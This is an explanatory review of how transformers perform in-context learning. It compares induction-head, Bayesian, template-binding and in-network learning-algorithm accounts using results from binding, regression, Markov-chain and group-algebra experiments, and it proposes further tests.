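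Li and Webb's second task is closer to binding. A prompt lists two pairs and then repeats the first word of one of them, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". The training prompts use arbitrary tokens instead of words, with new pairings each time. Li and Webb averaged the activity at the last word over prompts that asked about the first pair, did the same for the second pair, and swapped the averages as before. A flip now means the network gives the other pair's answer. The flip rate was 100% for both a transformer and a perceptron. It fell to 44% when each token could serve only as a name or only as an attribute during training, and to 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens.

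The swap worked for names that had not contributed to the averages, so the network's representation of "first pair" or "second pair" doesn't depend on a particular name. But the swap changes only which pair the network looks up. Li and Webb did not repeat Feng and Steinhardt's test of swapping the identifiers on the stored words. That test would show more directly whether the small networks attach each attribute to its name or only remember which pair came first.

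## Can other accounts of in-context learning explain the same results?

A network can represent a rule without storing it as a template, so other explanations could also account for the results on roles. The main alternatives are based on induction heads, Bayesian inference and learning algorithms that run inside the network. Two useful cases for comparing these accounts are a familiar pattern filled with new tokens and a pattern that never occurred in training. A clone-structured causal graph with rebinding can handle new tokens, but it needs a stored path for every pattern.

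### Induction heads

An induction head normally relies on an attention head in an earlier layer, which copies each token's identity into the position after it. The induction head can then attend to a position whose previous token matches the current one. This works for any tokens, so it can handle new ones if the pattern is plain repetition.

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads and in-context learning appear together. Models with more than one layer predicted the 500th token better than the 50th, and this advantage rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A gain of 0.4 nats makes the right token about 1.5 times as probable. Induction heads formed in these models during the same period, while one-layer models developed neither the heads nor the larger advantage.

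Other changes could have happened in that window too, so Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture. They let each head mix a token's key, the vector that attention searches, with the key of the previous token, so that one layer could do what normally takes two. One-layer models with this change learned in context, and deeper models did so earlier in training than they did without it. When they disabled the induction heads in small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared.

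Olsson and colleagues had no such test for their largest models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports one on synthetic sequences for language models of moderate size. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted tokens no better than chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model became much worse. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. Researchers also understand fairly well how the circuit forms. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time the circuit takes to form in a minimal task grows with the square of the context length.

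This is strong evidence that induction heads matter, but literal copying can't reverse a list. On the prompt `[ P Q R S ] [ S R Q P ] / [ K M N T ] [`, the copying rule would fail at every step, even if something else supplied the right token each time:

| Current token | What followed it earlier | Right next token |
|---|---|---|
| [ | P, S or K | T |
| T | ] | N |
| N | T | M |
| M | N | K |
| K | M | ] |

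Changing the rule could fix most of this. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a variant in GPT-2 in which one head finds the earlier copy of the current token and passes on its position, and a second head attends to the position after it. If the second head attended to the position before it instead, the circuit would go from T to N, then to M and K. Other parts of the network would have to find T at the start and stop after K. This circuit would work for any tokens, but it would only reverse lists, so it would amount to a stored template based on position.

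Another possibility is that the heads match similar tokens. Olsson and colleagues gave a 13-billion-parameter model lines such as "April frog: 0" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colons, one induction head put about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier positions, compared with the 25% expected if it spread attention evenly over four equally common categories.

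However, the head can treat a frog like a lion because the model already represents both as animals. The only connection between T and S is that each is the last item in its list. Earlier layers would have to represent that position, the induction head would have to copy it instead of the letter S, and later layers would have to turn it into T. Symbolic induction heads in Llama do something close to this for the ABA rule.

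An induction account extended in this way already includes slots and binding. It differs from the template account in that the network gets the pattern from the worked example and needs no stored copy. It therefore predicts that a network can follow a pattern absent from training, provided the prompt demonstrates the pattern and the network can represent the places involved.

### Does Bayesian inference suffice?

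Swaminathan and colleagues argue that Bayesian inference explains the GINC results but not success on new tokens. They criticize the theory of Xie and colleagues, in which a token that no hidden state can emit has zero probability, however well the model infers the concept.

But a Bayesian model can also treat the assignment of tokens to slots as unknown. If c is a template and b is an assignment, its prediction is

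p(output | prompt) = Σ_c Σ_b p(output | c, b, prompt) · p(c, b | prompt)

Consider the prompt `[ K M P ] [ P M K ]` and three equally likely templates: reversal, forward shift and backward shift. With 20 possible letters and a different letter in each slot, each template has 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 equally likely assignments. The first list leaves only one, with K in the first slot, M in the second and P in the third. Reversal then produces P M K, the forward shift P K M, and the backward shift M P K. Only reversal matches the second list, so it has probability 1.

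After one round of rebinding, reversal had a probability of only about 0.89 on the same prompt. The results differ because expectation-maximisation allowed a slot to emit K and M half the time each, which this Bayesian model rules out. Both methods infer a template and its bindings together. Rebinding keeps probabilities over the hidden states but uses a single estimate of the emission matrix, so it is a reasonable approximation to Bayesian inference over both.

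The objection therefore works against the model of Xie and colleagues, but not against Bayesian inference in general. Swaminathan and colleagues describe Bayesian accounts as higher-level and normative, unlike mechanistic explanations such as induction heads. A Bayesian account specifies the best prediction under certain assumptions, and rebinding is one way to compute such a prediction, so the two are compatible at that level.

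The disagreement about assumptions matters, though, because it changes what each model predicts for new tokens and new patterns. A Bayesian predictor limited to the three templates above can't explain a prompt that turns K M P into M K P, but one that covers all six orders of three items can identify the right order from one example. A Bayesian account of in-context learning predicts very little until someone specifies the *prior*, which is the set of possibilities and how probable each one is at the start.

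### Learning algorithms inside the network

Some tasks don't seem to involve selecting a pattern. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), each prompt contains pairs (x, y), where the input x is a list of 20 numbers and the output is y = w · x. The weights w are also 20 numbers, drawn at random for each prompt. The transformer has to predict y for a new x. Trained transformers performed about as well as least squares, the standard method for fitting such weights and the best possible one here.

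Since w can vary continuously, no finite set of weight vectors covers every case exactly. The correct output also usually isn't in the prompt, so the network can't copy it as it would a letter. If we call "w · x" a template and w its slot, the network would have to calculate what goes in the slot, whereas a clone graph's slots only hold tokens it has seen.

*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) shows how a network could make this calculation. *Gradient descent*, the usual method for training neural networks, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For the squared error ½ Σᵢ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)², one step of size η from w = 0 gives w = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a new input x is then

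η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

This has the form of an attention head. The head takes the dot product xᵢ · x of each example's input with the new input and uses it to weight that example's output yᵢ. The match is exact for *linear attention*, which omits the usual rescaling of the attention weights to add up to 1.

For example, suppose the prompt shows that (1, 0) gives 2 and (0, 1) gives 3. With η = 1, the prediction for (1, 1) is 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 5, which is correct. If the examples are instead (1, 0) with output 2 and (1, 1) with output 5, the prediction for (0, 1) is 5, although the right answer is 3. A deeper network can take more steps, which would reduce the error.

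The weights of trained linear-attention networks matched the gradient-descent construction. But gradient descent isn't the only algorithm attention can run. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) constructs a linear-attention network that computes the least-squares answer directly from its formula rather than in steps. Regression experiments are therefore better evidence that transformers can run a learning algorithm than that the algorithm is gradient descent.

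The same idea could even explain list reversal, if the network learns about places instead of letters. Let uᵢ be a vector for place i in the answer and vⱼ one for place j in the original list, with all the u vectors at right angles to each other and of length 1. A worked example that reverses four items links u₁ to v₄, u₂ to v₃, u₃ to v₂ and u₄ to v₁. One step of gradient descent from zero, with η = 1, gives the matrix

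W = v₄u₁ᵀ + v₃u₂ᵀ + v₂u₃ᵀ + v₁u₄ᵀ

Then Wu₁ = v₄, so the answer to the next list starts with its fourth item. This works for new tokens and for all 24 possible orders, including any absent from training. A learner that worked on the letters would learn only that P goes with S, which doesn't help with K M N T. As with induction heads, much of the task is representing the items' places in the list. The regression experiments don't test whether a network can do that.

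### When do networks recognise tasks, and when do they generalise?

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied how many different weight vectors a transformer saw in training. They compared the trained networks with two ideal methods. The first assumes that the prompt uses one of the training vectors, and averages them according to how well each fits the examples. The second, ridge regression, allows any weights but penalizes large ones.

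A case with a single weight shows how differently these methods behave. Suppose the training weights are 1 and 3, the noise has variance 0.25, and the true weight is 2.2. If every example has x = 1 and y = 2.2, the estimates are:

| Examples | From the two stored weights | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 1.76 |
| 16 | 3.00 | 2.17 |

With more examples, the stored-task method converges on the wrong weight, 3, because 3 is closer than 1 to the true weight of 2.2. Ridge regression's estimate gets closer to 2.2.

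In eight dimensions, transformers trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the stored-task method, doing well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. The effect of extra training data reversed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, more data on the same tasks made the transformers rely more on the stored ones, while above it, more data brought them closer to ridge regression, even though the number of tasks was still finite. More layers or longer internal vectors raised the threshold, and stronger weight decay lowered it.

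Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold "non-Bayesian", because the best predictor for the training data would still use the finite list of tasks. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reply that ridge regression is Bayesian too, but with a prior that covers all possible weights. They describe training as a competition between a memorising predictor and a generalising one. After N training steps on D tasks, the log odds in favour of the memorising predictor are

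η(N, D) = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

ΔL measures how much better the memorising predictor fits the training data, and ΔK^β measures how much more complex it is. The constants α, β and γ are fitted to the network's behaviour. (This η is unrelated to the step size above.) Early in training, the complexity penalty favours generalising. As N grows, the better fit from memorising can outweigh that penalty, and the network loses its ability to handle new tasks. More tasks make the memorising predictor more complex, which delays the change.

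With only these three constants, the formula predicted transformers' outputs very well in three settings, including regression (an average R² of 0.97). The fitted complexity penalty was smaller for wider networks, which offers a reason why larger networks memorise more. Unlike Raventós and colleagues, Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks kept drifting slowly towards memorising during long training, even with many tasks.

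Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, show that the two strategies can use different circuits. They trained two-layer transformers to predict sequences from K Markov chains, each with its own table of transition probabilities between ten states. With few chains, the network averaged information about neighbouring pairs of states into a *task vector*, which identified the chain. Copying the task vector from one prompt into another made the network predict from the table of the first prompt's chain. With more than about 94 chains, the network instead formed an induction head that estimated the transition probabilities from the prompt.

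Near this threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed, and most runs clearly went one way or the other. Slowing the learning of the induction circuit, without changing the architecture, roughly doubled the threshold. The circuit that became useful first seems to have suppressed the other. With more than 94 chains but fewer than about 7,000, the network generalised for a while and later memorised. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, because the switch to memorising took longer and longer as the number of chains approached it.

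These results make it hard to defend a single account of in-context learning for all transformers. The same architecture can recognise stored tasks or work out new ones, depending on its data and how long it trains. Retrieval and learning can also work together. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, studied regression tasks arranged like the ends of a tree's branches. A tree with three levels of branches has seven numbers to measure, but only three of them matter for any one task. A deep network can measure one number per layer and use the result to choose the next. In trained networks, patching confirmed that the running estimate of the task controlled what later layers measured.

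However, none of these experiments includes a template with open slots. A stored weight vector or transition table specifies the whole task, so the memorising networks retrieve a task without binding anything to slots. A template specifies part of a task and the prompt supplies the rest, so using one falls between the two strategies. The list and matrix tasks used to test clone graphs had only 13 operations, so a transformer trained on them might well store each one. It would be less likely to do so with thousands of operations.

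### In-Context Algebra

*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which tokens have no fixed meaning. Each prompt is a series of facts about one or more *groups*. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements into another element of the set. One element, the *identity*, leaves every element unchanged when combined with it, and each element has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. For example, the hours on a clock form a group under addition, with 12 as the identity.

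Suppose a group has three elements that combine like 0, 1 and 2 on a three-hour clock. One prompt might call them d, p and k, so that `pp=k` means 1 + 1 = 2. In the next prompt, k could stand for 0 or for an element of a different group. The network has to infer what each letter stands for from the facts in the prompt.

Todd and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on 11 kinds of group with up to ten elements, using 16 letters and 200 facts per prompt. It became nearly perfect, even on questions where neither the fact nor its reversed form appeared elsewhere in the prompt. It did almost as well on eight-element groups that were not in its training data.

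They then tested whether particular strategies could account for this:

- *Copying.* If `kc=f` appears earlier, the answer to `kc=` is f. If only `ck=f` appears, the network also tends to answer f.
- *Identity recognition.* If `dc=c` appears, d is the identity, so the answer to `dp=` is p.
- *Cancellation.* Two different elements combined with p on the same side can't give the same result. If the group consists of d, p and k, and the prompt contains `pd=p` and `pp=k`, then `pk=` can be neither p nor k. It must be d.

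A single attention head did most of the copying. When Todd and colleagues patched its output from a prompt with a repeated fact into a prompt without one, the probability of the copied answer rose by 0.91 on average. The increase was 0.48 for reversed facts. The head also copied when doing so was wrong. It promoted the answer from an added false version of a fact along with the correct answer, and it copied from reversed facts even in groups where order matters.

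The network solved identity questions in two steps. One head raised the scores of both letters in the question, and the copying head lowered the score of the identity. Todd and colleagues found a direction in the network's activity that separated identity questions from others. When they shifted the activity for an ordinary question along this direction, the network gave both letters in the question similarly high scores. When they then added a false fact that made one of these letters look like the identity, that letter's score fell.

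For cancellation, the researchers looked for separate representations of the group's members and of the letters already ruled out. When they combined the members from one prompt with the ruled-out letters from another, the network gave the one remaining letter in 99.8% of cases. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they had trained the swapped part of the activity to produce exactly this result. Still, simple classifiers could also read the group's members from that part.

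Averaged over prompts of different lengths, these strategies and associativity could together solve 84.7% of the questions that copying can't, and the network solved 87.3%. The figures are close, but the first includes every question the strategies could solve, whether or not the network used them. Associativity contributes 16.9 points to that figure, yet the network correctly answered only about 60% of the questions designed to test associativity.

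### Are these mechanisms templates?

The identity rule fits the template account well. The network learned in training that combining the identity with x gives x, and the prompt determines which letter is the identity and which is x. Copying from a reversed fact works similarly, using a pattern that turns `xy=z` into `yx=z`.

The template account fits cancellation less well, because the answer is whatever remains after the network has ruled out the other letters, so no earlier fact has to contain it in the matching place. If this procedure counted as a template for reasoning, almost any general rule would too, and the account would no longer predict much.

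A clone graph could in principle use larger templates, storing the whole combination table of a three-element group, which has nine facts, and binding new letters to the elements. It would then fail on a group whose table it had not learned. The transformer succeeded on new groups, which is good evidence that it doesn't mainly retrieve complete tables. It seems to have learned smaller rules that many groups share. In structures that aren't groups but still obey cancellation, the transformer did well on questions that cancellation could solve, but it got at most half of all the non-copying questions right.

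Literal induction explains only the verbatim copying. A Bayesian predictor that considered only the 11 training groups would fail on new groups. An ideal Bayesian predictor with a broader prior should have handled associativity better. On questions designed to test cancellation, accuracy fell from 97% with 50 facts to 76% with 200, but extra true facts shouldn't hurt an ideal predictor. However, the long prompts built for this test are unusual, because most ordinary prompts of that length would contain a fact to copy.

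In-Context Algebra tests whether a network can give familiar tokens new roles and whether it can apply what it has learned to a new structure. It doesn't test unseen tokens, because all 16 letters occurred throughout training.

### Experiments that would separate the accounts

Once each account includes enough detail to handle new tokens, new patterns separate them better:

| Account | Familiar pattern, new tokens | New pattern with an example |
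|---|---|---|
| Literal induction | Works for repetition only | Works for repetition only |
| Induction over places or roles | Works | Works if the network can represent the places |
| Bayesian inference over complete stored tasks | Fails | Fails |
| Stored templates with binding | Works | Fails |
| Bayesian inference over patterns and bindings | Works | Works if the prior includes the pattern |
| Learning algorithm that works on places | Works | Works if the algorithm can fit the pattern |

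Lists of six items would make a good test, because they have 720 possible orders. Researchers could train transformers on 4, 16, 64 or 256 of these orders, keeping the total number of prompts the same, and then show them one worked example of an order left out of training. A network that compares places should succeed on the new order, while one that stores templates should fail, even if it handles trained orders perfectly with new tokens. The work on task diversity suggests that networks would begin to succeed as the number of training orders grew. The new tokens should be ones the network has learned to output in another task, so that an inability to produce unseen tokens isn't mistaken for a missing template.

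Patching could then show whether the mechanism also changes. In a network that has learned only a few orders, copying the activity that carries the rule from one prompt to another should make the network follow one of those orders in the second prompt. If the same method also transfers an order left out of training, the network must have built its representation of that order from the example. The two prompts should use different letters so that the patch can't carry the answer. Finding a task vector wouldn't prove that a network has memorised its tasks, because Gibson and colleagues found that this type of circuit can also generalise under some conditions.

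Prompts with conflicting examples could help distinguish Bayesian inference from a learning algorithm that averages over examples. Suppose one prompt has two examples that reverse a list and one that shifts it, and another has 20 reversals and ten shifts. The averaging algorithm would give reversal a weight of two-thirds in both prompts. A Bayesian predictor that models each prompt as following one rule, with a 10% chance that any example mistakenly follows the other, would give odds of 9 to 1 for reversal in the short prompt and about 3.5 billion to 1 in the long one. If it instead modeled the rule as drawn separately for each example, it would behave much more like the averaging algorithm, so for this test, each training prompt would need to follow a single rule.
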